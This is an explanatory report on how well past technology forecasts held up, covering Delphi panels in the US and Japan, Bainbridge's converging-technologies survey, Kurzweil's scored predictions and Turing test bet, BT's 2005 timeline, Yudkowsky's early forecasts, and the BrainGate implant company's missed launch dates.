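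Panelists still disagreed on some questions after the final round, including a direct link between brain and computer, which Gordon and Helmer listed among the ideas that had surprised them. The science panel also considered education by recording information directly on the brain, for which its median estimate was the year 2600.

### Panels checked decades later

The 1964 experts scored poorly in Mullins's study. RAND's own short review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists artificial organs and oral contraception as successes and population as a clear miss. The panel expected about 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020. The panel's population estimates were well below a simple continuation of past growth, and would have been more accurate if they had stayed closer to that trend.

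Japan has the longest record of checking such surveys. Its government has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, normally with two rounds and a thirty-year horizon. The first five each drew between about 1,300 and 2,500 responses. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in those five surveys had fully or partly come true by the end of 2009.

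Most of that 70% consists of partial successes. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所), in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), set out how the topics stood roughly twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
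| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes may have fallen because the mix of topics changed, rather than because the experts were getting worse. Near-term topics made up 24% of the first survey but under 2% of the fifth. The later surveys also had more topics about technologies spreading through society, and assessors often rated these "partly realised" because it was hard to say when they were complete.

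The assessors were generous with the "partly" rating. By the end of 2009, they had given it to a direct interface between a brain and a computer, forecast for 2020, and to artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, forecast for 2017. Yokoo lists both among thirteen topics that arrived more than five years early, but none of the thirteen had been fully realised.

The choice of topics may also have raised the first survey's score. NISTEP, which runs the surveys, originally checked 530 of the 644 topics from 1971. It selected those forecast for before 1991 and any later ones that had come about, so the later ones could only count as successes. A more recent check, the Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and again found about 70% at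 least partly realised. Its sample included 147 topics from the fifth survey that assessors had earlier judged unrealised, which if anything made a high score harder to reach.

None of these percentages measures timing. The assessors did not compare forecast years with actual years because they often could not say exactly when a topic had been realised. Individual topics give some idea of the timing errors. In 1977 the panel expected that a practical way to stop cancer cells from spreading would exist by 1993. By 1992 the forecast had moved to 2007 in one field of the survey and 2011 in another, 14 and 18 years later than the original date.

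Some forecasts were also far too late. In the sixth survey, the experts' forecast for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells was 2015. In February 1997, just after they had answered, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. Yokoo uses the case to illustrate how a median can hide a minority who forecast more accurately. Early arrivals were common in biology. Of the 46 life-science topics in the fifth survey that were forecast for after 2010, 29 were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early.

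Evidence from smaller studies on how well Delphi works is mixed. In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) re-examined a 1987 survey by Parente, in which fifty licensed professionals judged 31 possible developments in a therapy for people with impaired thinking or memory. About 80% of their judgements of whether an event would happen were right, and their errors leaned towards predicting events that did not happen. Their predicted dates were accurate to within one to five years. The results are encouraging, but some of the dates used to check the predictions were recalled by twelve other professionals, and Parente was checking his own survey.

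Finley and Parente found small errors, but Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi and found that their forecasts had been too optimistic and that many had become disillusioned with the project. In *Delphi method applicability in drug foresight*, experts correctly expected drug use and public approval of it to rise over ten years, but they also expected a marked increase in new synthetic drugs, which did not happen.

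### Bainbridge's 76 applications

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on what they called converging technologies: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. More conferences and several books followed. The third book, *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2006), describes the convergence as "a major phase change in the nature of science and technology". Both editors worked at the foundation.

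William Bainbridge's survey, often dated to 2005, is in the book's first appendix. Bainbridge took 76 applications that the reports had frequently mentioned and asked 26 of the reports' contributors to estimate when each would be substantially achieved and to rate its benefit from 0 to 10. Unlike a Delphi, the survey was a single poll, so the contributors could not see one another's answers, give reasons or revise their dates.

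Bainbridge wrote that he could not expect the contributors to predict accurately when the applications would arrive. He wanted a convenient way to record how far off they thought each goal was. Treating the dates as firm commitments would therefore be unfair, though they can still be compared with what happened. The contributors' medians run from 2010 to 2085, and 41 of the 76 fall in 2025 or earlier. All the medians end in 0 or 5, which suggests that the contributors were rounding.

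| Application | Median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant access to tailored information for individuals anywhere in the world | 2015 | Too early as worded |
| National security strengthened by, among other things, "invulnerable data networks" | 2020 | Too early |
| A portable AI adviser that understands its user's emotions, carried by many people | 2025 | About right, on a loose reading |
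| Fast, broadband brain–machine interfaces that transform factory work, driving and war | 2030 | Not yet due; looks too early |
| Affordable sequencing of each person's genome | 2035 | About 20 years too late |
| 3D printers widely used for local manufacture | 2035 | Probably too late |
| Soldiers controlling vehicles and weapons by thought | 2045 | Open |
| The power and knowledge to build machines equivalent to the human brain | 2085 | Open; looks too late |

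Genome sequencing is the clearest case of excessive caution. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing one person's genome fell below $1,500 in late 2015. That gives a timing error of about −20 years on a forecast of only thirty years. In 2023 UK Biobank, a British health research project, released the genomes of nearly half a million people. The US institute had been funding work towards a $1,000 genome since 2004, so the goal was already public when Bainbridge ran the survey. The original item also predicted that "we will fully understand genetic variations in human performance", which has not happened, so a strict judge would leave the whole item open.

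The 3D printing forecast sets no threshold for "widely used", but it does require that people use the printers to make finished objects and parts, not just prototypes. GE had printed 100,000 fuel nozzle tips for jet engines by 2021, and the market research firm Context counted more than a million entry-level printers shipped in the first quarter of 2025. This is probably enough to meet the forecast's criteria, about a decade before the median date.

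Two forecasts with earlier dates erred in the opposite direction and were too optimistic. Everyone was supposed to have instant access to information by 2015, but the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025. The panel expected invulnerable networks by 2020, but in December of that year US government departments discovered that intruders had entered their systems through software from the company SolarWinds.

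The AI adviser is the panel's most impressive forecast. OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users of its chatbot ChatGPT in mid-2025, and people use it on their phones to ask for advice. Whether it understands their emotions depends on what "understands" means. Bainbridge had a particular interest in this item and wrote a chapter about a personal AI adviser for the same book.

Brain–machine interfaces would have to advance very quickly from the few dozen trial implants of China's NEO device to meet the 2030 date. *The Evolving Brain-Machine Interface*, from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), still treats rapid, widespread use as a prospect. It describes a Chinese plan for technical breakthroughs by 2027, followed by common standards and mass manufacturing, with a competitive industry by 2030. Meeting that schedule would give China a new industry by 2030, which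 would still fall far short of interfaces that transform factory work and control cars.

The 2045 item on soldiers goes further than steering a drone by thought, because the commands are supposed to take effect instantly, possibly before the soldier has fully formed them. Contributors gave it 4.5 out of 10 for benefit, the lowest rating of all 76 applications. The 2085 item would be met once the necessary computing power and knowledge existed, even if nobody built the machine, but it gives no test of what is "functionally equivalent to the human brain". By December 2026, AI had advanced far enough in language, programming and mathematics that 2085 looked too late.

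### Early arrivals and vague promises

To judge whether the panel was generally too cautious, the 41 applications with medians of 2025 or earlier are a fairer sample than genomes and 3D printers, because the only error we can detect by 2026 in a forecast for 2035 is that it was too late.

Few of the 41 predictions are precise enough to score. For example, the contributors expected the work of scientists to be "revolutionized" by 2020 through methods borrowed from other sciences, and robots and software agents to be "far more useful" by 2025. An enthusiast could count both as successes and a sceptic neither, so any overall percentage would depend more on who did the scoring than on the panel's accuracy.

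The individual results still show that the same 26 people could give dates that were far too late for one technology and too early for another. Japan's experts also made both kinds of error. Dolly the sheep was cloned long before they expected, while they kept pushing back the date for drugs to stop cancer spreading. Shifting all of the panel's dates by a fixed number of years would not have corrected both kinds of error.

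### What the medians leave out

Bainbridge reported medians because they are not sensitive to extreme answers, such as the rare prediction that an application would never be achieved. That is a sensible reason, but he published no quartiles or other measure of spread. The median for the brain-equivalent machine could be 2085 if all 26 contributors had given dates between 2075 and 2095, or if twelve had said 2040, two had said 2085 and twelve had said 2200. A government that saw the full answers would prepare very differently in the two cases.

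With 26 answers, the median is normally the midpoint between the thirteenth and fourteenth. Answers of 2070 and 2100 in those two places would give a median of 2085, so possibly nobody gave that year.

The 1964 study gives a rough idea of how much a panel might disagree. Gordon and Helmer found that the gap between the quartiles was, on average, about as long as the time from the survey to the median date, with a third of the gap before the median and two-thirds after it. If Bainbridge's contributors had disagreed as much in 2005, the quartiles would have been about 2025 and 2055 for the genome item, and about 2058 and 2138 for the brain-equivalent machine. On these figures, fewer than a quarter of the contributors would have expected cheap genomes as early as 2015. Bainbridge's actual ranges may well have been wider, because Gordon and Helmer's panels had already had several rounds in which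 to converge.

A second round might have helped with that item, because a contributor who knew about the effort to reach a $1,000 genome could have told the other 25 about it. In a single poll, that person could only submit an early date, which would barely change the median. But the Dolly forecast is a reason not to expect too much from extra rounds, since Japan's experts made it after two rounds.

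The panel's expertise matters most for the AI forecast. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, a summary by a research group that collects forecasts about AI, checked who contributed to what appears to be one of the converging technologies reports. Most contributors seemed to come from government, national laboratories, universities and companies, and few worked on AI. They included the head of the National Science Foundation's behavioural and cognitive sciences division and someone from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. So the panel's 2085 forecast is weak evidence of what AI researchers believed in 2005. Surveys of AI researchers are separate evidence and have their own problems.

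The contributors were more cautious than the programme's publicity, even though they were judging ideas from reports they had helped to write. The overview of the first report, in 2002, presented fast interfaces between brains and machines as achievable within ten to twenty years, or by 2022 at the latest. When Bainbridge asked the contributors for a date, their median answer was 2030. Asking for a date on each item seems to have made them more realistic, although 2030 is probably still too early.

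### The European objection

The American programme had critics at the time. In 2004 a European Commission expert group published *Converging Technologies – Shaping the Future of European Societies*, written up by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann. The group wanted Europe to choose its social goals first and then direct research towards them. It also preferred "engineering for the mind", such as better tools for learning, to "engineering of the mind", which would alter people.

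Bainbridge and Roco did not treat this as an attack. Their introduction cites Nordmann's report among publications that had made progress in understanding how new technology affects society, and Roco accepts in his chapter that development must respect human integrity, dignity and welfare. But they write that the question at the meetings had moved from whether such visionary work would have an impact to "how and when". In the European group's view, this left out the question of which technologies people should want.

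In a 2007 article, *If and Then*, Nordmann argued that writers on future technology often begin with "if this became possible" and then discuss the consequences as though it were bound to happen, without considering how likely it is. Bainbridge let his contributors answer "never", but he did not ask them how likely each application was.

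## Dated predictions by individual forecasters

Panels rarely reassemble to check their forecasts, but some individuals make predictions for decades while their readers check the results. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early reading machines for the blind, probably has the most thoroughly scored record. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Later estimates of his predictions' accuracy range from 7% to 94%.

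### Six scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil began the scoring himself. Early in 2010 a blogger listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed to have failed. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", or 94% together. That October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two categories make up the 86% that his admirers often quote.

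In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) divided the same material into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people made 531 ratings, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% and 57% respectively. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Only about a quarter of those ratings were true or weakly true, and half were plain "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they rated false.

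Dan Luu, a programmer who compared the records of several well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Luu used a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an article praising Kurzweil had cited alongside the 86% figure.

| Scorer | Material | Right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
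| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% of ratings |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | About 24% of ratings |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% |

The lowest and highest figures describe different sets of predictions. Wikipedia's editors probably preferred striking claims to mundane ones, such as laptops getting thinner. But the first four rows all cover one book's predictions for one year, so most of the gap between 94% and 30% must come from differences in scoring.

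### Splitting, vague words and late arrivals

In one sentence of the book, Kurzweil predicted that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers and that these would have become much lighter and thinner. He counted this as two predictions and marked both correct. The next sentence also makes two claims, that personal computers come in many sizes and shapes and that they "are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He counted this as one prediction and also marked it correct. Had he split it like the first, he would have had to grade the claim about clothing and jewelry separately. His evidence for that claim included hearing aids, music players worn on a sleeve, and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.

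Scorers differed in how they divided the text into predictions. Kurzweil treated a whole paragraph about computers that people talk to as one prediction and marked it partially correct. The volunteers rated parts of it separately, including a statement that these systems would often have animated personalities, so they could record several failures where he recorded one partial success.

Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise a forecaster's score. The book predicted that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first statement false and the second true, but questioned whether the second deserved a point. The pair would be false if counted as one prediction, but splitting it gives a score of 50% because local roads stayed mostly conventional.

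Vague words cause as much trouble. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack their circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" in 2009. He marked this correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors were already made in layers, although he also quoted a forecast that one newer type would have only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. IEEE Spectrum called three-dimensional chips a niche product. "Commonly" is vague enough to support either judgement. His mark of "correct" is harder to defend for the prediction that computers would routinely have cameras and reliably recognise their owners' faces, since he conceded in his notes that such recognition was not yet in wide use.

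Armstrong's volunteers were told to interpret each statement as a reader in 1999 would have, and to give ambiguous ones no benefit of the doubt. Neither they nor Kurzweil, who assessed his own predictions, was neutral. The volunteers were probably less charitable than he was, and some may not have known about the latest products.

In judging dated predictions, the most important choice is how to treat those that come true late. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match what he took to be the hardware capacity of the human brain, 20 million billion calculations per second, by 2009. The IBM machine he cited from around that date ran at a little over one million billion. He marked the prediction "essentially correct" because IBM was building a machine with the predicted speed, due to start running in 2012. A critic called the same prediction "wildly, laughably wrong". If speed doubles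 every year, a shortfall of nearly twentyfold is a delay of little more than four years.

Armstrong's volunteers had to accept events up to the end of 2011, so a machine that started in 2012 would be too late to count. Under the 30% rule that Fye and colleagues used, a ten-year forecast has a margin of three years, so the same machine would count. None of these cut-offs is obviously right, but a scorer should choose one before looking at the results.

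### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil accuses his critics of selection bias, with some justification. One commentator listed five predictions as false and three as accurate, and ignored the rest. Luu's choice of Wikipedia's list is open to a similar objection. Kurzweil also argues that he made predictions by decade, so an error of a few years should not count against him. He writes that his critics said he would be wrong by decades or centuries, or that the events would never happen, and never said that he would be off by a few years.

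That argument is reasonable for judging whose general picture of the future was better, but poor for judging dates, which were the reason Kurzweil took up forecasting. He explains in the same essay that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he began studying trends to finish his own projects at the right moment. A prediction could be essentially correct and still lead a company to launch a product three years too early.

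He also counted predictions as successes before they had come true. In October 2010 he marked twelve as "essentially correct" because he thought they were likely to come true within the next year or two. Without those twelve, his score falls to 78%. He could have avoided the argument over whether late predictions count by attaching probabilities in 1999, such as 50% by the end of 2009 and 80% by the end of 2014.

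Repeatedly extending a deadline is worse than missing it by a few years. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year annually, so that a person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu points out that the actual gain was then about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his date for this turning point to 2029. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reported that he still expected it in 2029. He put the current gain at about four months a year, which is lower than his 2001 figure even though he had predicted that the gain would increase.

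Even if assessors agreed on the percentage of Kurzweil's predictions that came true, it would not show how skilled a forecaster he is. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was very poor at assessing himself but an acceptable forecaster, because even 30% was much better than chance. But Armstrong did not calculate how many predictions would come true by chance, and the volunteers were instructed not to penalise trivial predictions. One prediction for 2019 was that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which scientists had known long before 1999. Luu scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, mostly for very conservative predictions.

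Some of Kurzweil's best-known successes are also less surprising than they look. In a 1990 book, he predicted that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and information services. IEEE Spectrum notes that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up information and exchange messages through Minitel, a national online service. His prediction in the same book that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998 was a better test because it had a clear criterion and a fixed deadline. A computer did so in 1997.

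Kurzweil predicted that chips built from carbon nanotubes would be prevalent by 2019, but silicon still had no serious competitor that year. He also predicted, correctly, that large neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, would be in wide use. A reader of Armstrong's results observed in 2020 that few people in 1999 would have expected this. Computing forecasts have done better than others overall, but in this case he predicted software better than chip materials.

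### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's most famous prediction, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. In the test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet against him in 2002. The $20,000 stake will go, with interest, to the winner's choice of charity. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

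Turing did not say how long the conversation should last or how many judges the machine should fool. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out rules that settle most of this. Three judges each spend two hours interviewing each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
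- When the judges rank the candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as those of two of the three people.

The ranking is surprisingly strict. Even if the judges could not tell the computer from a person, chance would often place two of the people above it, and it would fail. But the computer may get several attempts, because each test session must include at least three trials and the rules do not specify how many it has to pass. If every judge were equally likely to call it human or machine, it would meet the voting condition in half of all trials, but in at least one trial out of three about 88% of the time. A committee with one member chosen by each side and a neutral third can set the required number of passes in its detailed procedures, and it would be wise to do so before anyone runs the test.

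By 2026 AI systems had passed a much shorter version of the Turing test. In Jones and Bergen's (2026) *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, participants chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time and then chose which was human. Three systems did at least as well as chance when given suitable instructions. The best performer was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a particular personality and style, and 36% of the time without those instructions. Nearly 500 people took part, in conversations of five minutes or, in a separate replication, fifteen.

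This is good evidence about short online conversations with strangers, but much weaker evidence about the bet, whose judges have two hours with each candidate and can look for memory lapses or contradictions. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus objects that fooling many people briefly does not mean fooling a trained judge for hours. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) similarly criticizes an earlier experiment because brief exchanges give a machine few chances to lose track of the conversation. The instructions are a smaller concern, since the bet also tells its computer to respond in as human a way as possible and lets it invent a life history.

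Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's side. In September 2025, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass under the rules of the bet, based on 524 forecasters. Another Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, had a median date of April 2029, which implies a probability not far above 50% by the end of that year. The estimates may differ because the details of the tests differ or because different people answered. Quoting only one figure would give a misleading impression of how settled the question was.

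Kurzweil has already considered losing narrowly. In a film he was making in 2010, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money in that case, but argues that his vision would still be "essentially correct". Under the written rules, that argument can't affect the result, which is the main advantage of this prediction over the 147 he graded himself.

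### A right date for the wrong reasons

Kurzweil's date rested on a chain of assumptions, so a win in 2029 would not show that his method works. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the argument of his 2005 book. In that argument, the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, the data and models that researchers derive from the scans keep pace, and the models supply the software for human intelligence. Computers powerful enough to run that software arrive in the same period, and one passes the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

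A prediction that depends on several steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If four steps each independently have an 80% chance of happening on schedule, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A forecaster who finds every step convincing can easily feel far more than 41% sure of the conclusion. But the event's total probability also has to include the other ways it could happen, including ones nobody has thought of.

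The AI systems that fooled people in 2026 learned from enormous quantities of text, not from brain scans. In 2010 Kurzweil cited a Swiss project that expected to simulate a human-scale neocortex, the outer part of the brain, by 2018, but it did not succeed. His argument also relied on cheap computing, which did help make language models possible. He deserves credit for that assumption but very little for the steps about scanning, and someone weighing his next forecast should check which kind of assumption it depends on.

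### BT's list of possibilities

In August 2005 the British telecommunications company BT published *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005), a list of several hundred developments, most dated to a five-year window or a decade. Neild and Pearson offered the list as a way to start workshop discussions and warned readers, "We are just saying they are possible", but their preceding sentence refers to "what we are predicting will happen". If the entries are only possibilities, no outcome can show them to be wrong. But a date adds information to a possibility only if it means the event is more likely then than at other times.

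This count includes every entry in the main list that contains "AI" or "implant" and two about machines writing software, all with windows that closed by the end of 2020. Using this rule avoids choosing only the funniest entries, and it gives 26. Fourteen are too vague to score, including "AI students", "AI football manager" and "Some implants seen as status symbols". The other twelve specify an event or an amount that someone could reasonably check.

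| Entry | Window | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of insects by neural implants | 2006–2010 | Happened on time |
| Chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from a person | 2006–2010 | Happened later, for short chats |
| AI passes GCSE, the British exam at 16 | 2008–2012 | Happened later |
| AI passes A level, the exam at 18 | 2011–2015 | Happened later |
| Computers write most of their own software | 2013–2017 | Happened later, on a generous reading |
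| Most software written by machine | 2013–2017 | Happened later, at least in leading AI companies |
| AI gains a degree | 2013–2017 | Has not happened as worded |
| AI gains a master's degree | 2016–2020 | Has not happened as worded |
| AI member of parliament | 2016–2020 | Has not happened |
| Quiz shows screen contestants for implants | 2006–2010 | Has not happened |
| Location devices implanted into pets | 2008–2012 | Has not happened |
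| Implants for sensing "cyberspace entities" directly | 2013–2017 | Has not happened |

Only one of the twelve predictions came true within its window. In 2009, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, steered flying beetles by radio through implanted electrodes. Five more predictions came true later, and six have not come true.

Five of the eleven predictions, all about AI, came true roughly eight to sixteen years after their windows closed. Neild and Pearson were right about what AI would eventually do, but someone who planned for it in 2005 would have prepared much too soon. The implant predictions have come true only in insects or not at all, and it is too soon to know whether they were also early or simply wrong.

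Several of these verdicts depend on interpretation. Vets implant microchips in pets, but the chips only identify an animal when scanned and cannot show where it is. The chatbot entry is harder to judge. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, participants who could not tell the human from the machine would still have picked the right partner half the time by chance, so the result does not show what share of the population can reliably spot a machine. A strict judge could therefore move that entry to "has not happened".

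Neild and Pearson's timeline had AI progressing through the British education system in the same order as a human student, from GCSE in 2008–2012 to a doctorate in the 2020s. Language models could pass both GCSE and A-level exams by about 2023, with a gap much shorter than the three years in the timeline, and went on to harder subjects. Machines do not necessarily find tasks difficult in the same order as people do, so the human order was a poor guide to the dates.

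Neild and Pearson gave nearly every entry before 2020 the same five-year window, whether it concerned talking toys or a machine in parliament, so the width doesn't show how uncertain each prediction was. They also gave no probability that an event would fall inside its window. The outcome did so one time in twelve, which means the windows were much too narrow if Neild and Pearson meant them as likely ranges. If they meant only a possible time, the width gives a reader almost no information.

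### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, became one of the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone. Two forecasts he made before then, when he was about twenty, did not come true, which matters to readers deciding how far to trust his later warnings. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology that could build almost anything from individual molecules to arrive by 2010, and to lead to human extinction unless a superintelligent AI came first. In 2001 he expected the small institute he had helped found to build an AI that would surpass human abilities between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

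The AI forecast is unusual in having both a range and a most likely date. Its fifteen-year range was less cautious than it seems, because it started only four years after the forecast and the most likely years were near its beginning. Every year in the range also depended on the doubtful assumption that one small team would succeed, although the team had yet to show that its approach worked. The range therefore didn't account for the chance that the team would fail.

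Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected these and other examples in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Garfinkel argued that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's very high estimate of the risk from AI, given that some of Yudkowsky's earlier dramatic and confident forecasts looked wrong in hindsight. Garfinkel concentrated on the parts of the record that counted against Yudkowsky and was not trying to score all of it.

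Some readers objected that it was unfair to judge a man in his forties by what he had written at twenty. Others pointed out that a list of failures with no list of successes can't measure accuracy, and that Yudkowsky had taken the dangers of AI seriously long before most researchers did. His early concern deserves some weight, but it doesn't show that he estimated the probability of those dangers well.

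Yudkowsky had also disowned the early work years before Garfinkel wrote. He told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and in 2008 he published a series of essays about his younger self's mistakes. The essays deal mostly with his former belief that a superintelligent machine would automatically be moral, and much less with the dates he had predicted.

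Withdrawing a forecast when the reasons for it no longer hold is good practice, and Kurzweil's record would be easier to trust if he had done it more often. But a withdrawn forecast is still part of the record. A fair scorer would count Yudkowsky's 1999 and 2001 forecasts for the period in which he held them, and then count whatever replaced them. The replacements are difficult to score because much of his later writing about AI avoids giving dates.

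## Forecasts about brain implants and what happened

Predictions about brain implants are easier to check than most entries on BT's list, because the companies building the devices announced dates for specific steps, such as the first patient or the first sale. Nearly all of those dates were too early, even though many of the experiments behind them had worked.

### The 2001 list and the monkey behind it

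*Technology Review*'s January 2001 list, which Funk later scored by market size, included brain-machine interfaces. The deputy editor said the magazine wanted technologies that would "begin to have a major impact" over the next five years (Fried 2000, *Plastic chips, brain machines*). By early 2006, a few volunteers had tried an implant that let them control a computer, but no regulator had approved one for sale. "Major impact" is vague, but this meets the description only on a very generous reading.

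The magazine's article on the subject was more careful than the list. Regalado (2001), in *TR 10*, gave no date for a product and warned of "numerous stumbling blocks", including the need for electrodes that could record safely for long periods. The article described an experiment by Miguel Nicolelis, a neurobiologist at Duke University, with an owl monkey called Belle. Electrodes recorded about 90 neurons in four areas of her brain while she reached for one of four buttons to earn apple juice. The signals showed, a few tenths of a second before she moved, which movement she intended, and a robot used them to copy her arm movements in real time.

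This was an advance, but weak evidence about when a product would go on sale. Belle's arm worked, so the researchers could match her brain signals to movements she was making. A paralysed patient can't supply those movements, and nobody yet knew whether the relevant neurons would still fire normally after years of paralysis. In Technology Review's *Implanting Hope* (2005), a former head of the US government's research programme on such devices said that no animal study could have answered this. Belle's control of the robot arm also deteriorated quickly, according to Technology Review's *The Power of Thought* (2008), but a patient would need it to last for years.

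Suppose one reader in 2001 expected a product within five years and another expected one in twenty-five. Both could have predicted that a good laboratory would soon make a robot follow a monkey's brain signals, so Belle's success gave neither much reason to change their date. It was mainly evidence that the signals could be decoded at all.

### Cyberkinetics and BrainGate

John Donoghue, a neuroscientist at Brown University, co-founded Cyberkinetics in 2001 to bring this kind of work to patients. Its BrainGate system used a 100-electrode chip, which a surgeon pressed into the part of the brain that controls movement. A cable ran from a socket on the patient's head to a cart of computers.

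In January 2004 the company's chief executive, Timothy Surgenor, promoted the company at an investment conference. *Transforming Thoughts Into Deeds* (2004) reported that he expected five patients to have the implant by the end of the year and hoped to start larger trials in 2005 or 2006. If the trials went well, a product could be on the market by 2007. That October, Cyberkinetics' *Form 8-K* (2004), a filing for investors, put the launch about three to five years away, or between 2007 and 2009. By March 2005 the company hoped to be selling BrainGate within five years, or by early 2010, about three years later than the date given fourteen months earlier.

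The first human test came on time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed a pilot trial in spring 2004, and in June a surgeon implanted the chip in Matthew Nagle, a young man paralysed from the neck down by a stabbing. Nagle learned to read email, change television channels and open and close a prosthetic hand by imagining the movements. But the trial had only one patient that year, not the expected five. Medical Device Daily reported two patients by the end of March 2005, and Tufts University's *Project History and Clinical Research* gives a total of four for the pilot trial.

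*Transforming Thoughts Into Deeds* also described a rival implant from the company Neural Signals as FDA-approved and available to any patient with $50,000. A year later, *Technology Review* reported only that the FDA had let Neural Signals test its implants. The earlier article probably confused permission for research with approval for sale.

Cyberkinetics ran out of money before it could start a larger trial. By March 2005 it had raised a little over $15 million and spent about $10 million, and it needed another $40–50 million to reach approval. Pope's (2010) *Researchers and Entrepreneurs Move to Revive BrainGate* reported that its share price began to fall in 2006. In the near term, the company was relying on a different product, a stimulator for damaged nerves called Andara. The Gray Sheet's *Cyberkinetics Andara OFS Spinal Nerve Repair System To Launch By Year-End* reported that Andara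 might launch in late 2007, but the launch was delayed. OneMedPlace's *Cyberkinetics Neurotechnology Nearing Paralysis* reported that in 2008 the company had cash for only 30 more days and doubted that the FDA would approve Andara that year, if ever. Cyberkinetics sold its electrode business in 2008 for $982,000 and the BrainGate patents in 2009 for less than $1 million.

Surgenor blamed the financial markets, which had made raising capital "next to impossible". The 2008 crisis must have hurt, but the shares had already been falling for two years. Neurotech Reports' *Prevailing Over Paralysis* (2009), a trade editorial, argued that the company had won enormous publicity without building a good range of products, and could have brought in revenue sooner by buying proven muscle stimulators.

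Even with enough money, the company would probably have missed its dates. Brown University (2004) noted that a second, larger trial had to come before the device could be sold. The device also needed much more work before patients could use it by themselves. Nagle's equipment was about the size of a washing machine, and he could use it only when a technician was there to recalibrate it.

In its 2004 filing, the company listed most of what could go wrong: it might struggle to recruit patients or raise money, insurers might refuse to pay, and patients might prefer something less invasive. Companies routinely include such warnings, so the list doesn't show that the managers doubted their estimate of three to five years. But they didn't say how likely each problem was or how many years it might add, so investors couldn't use the warnings to adjust the estimate.

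### Neuralink's dates

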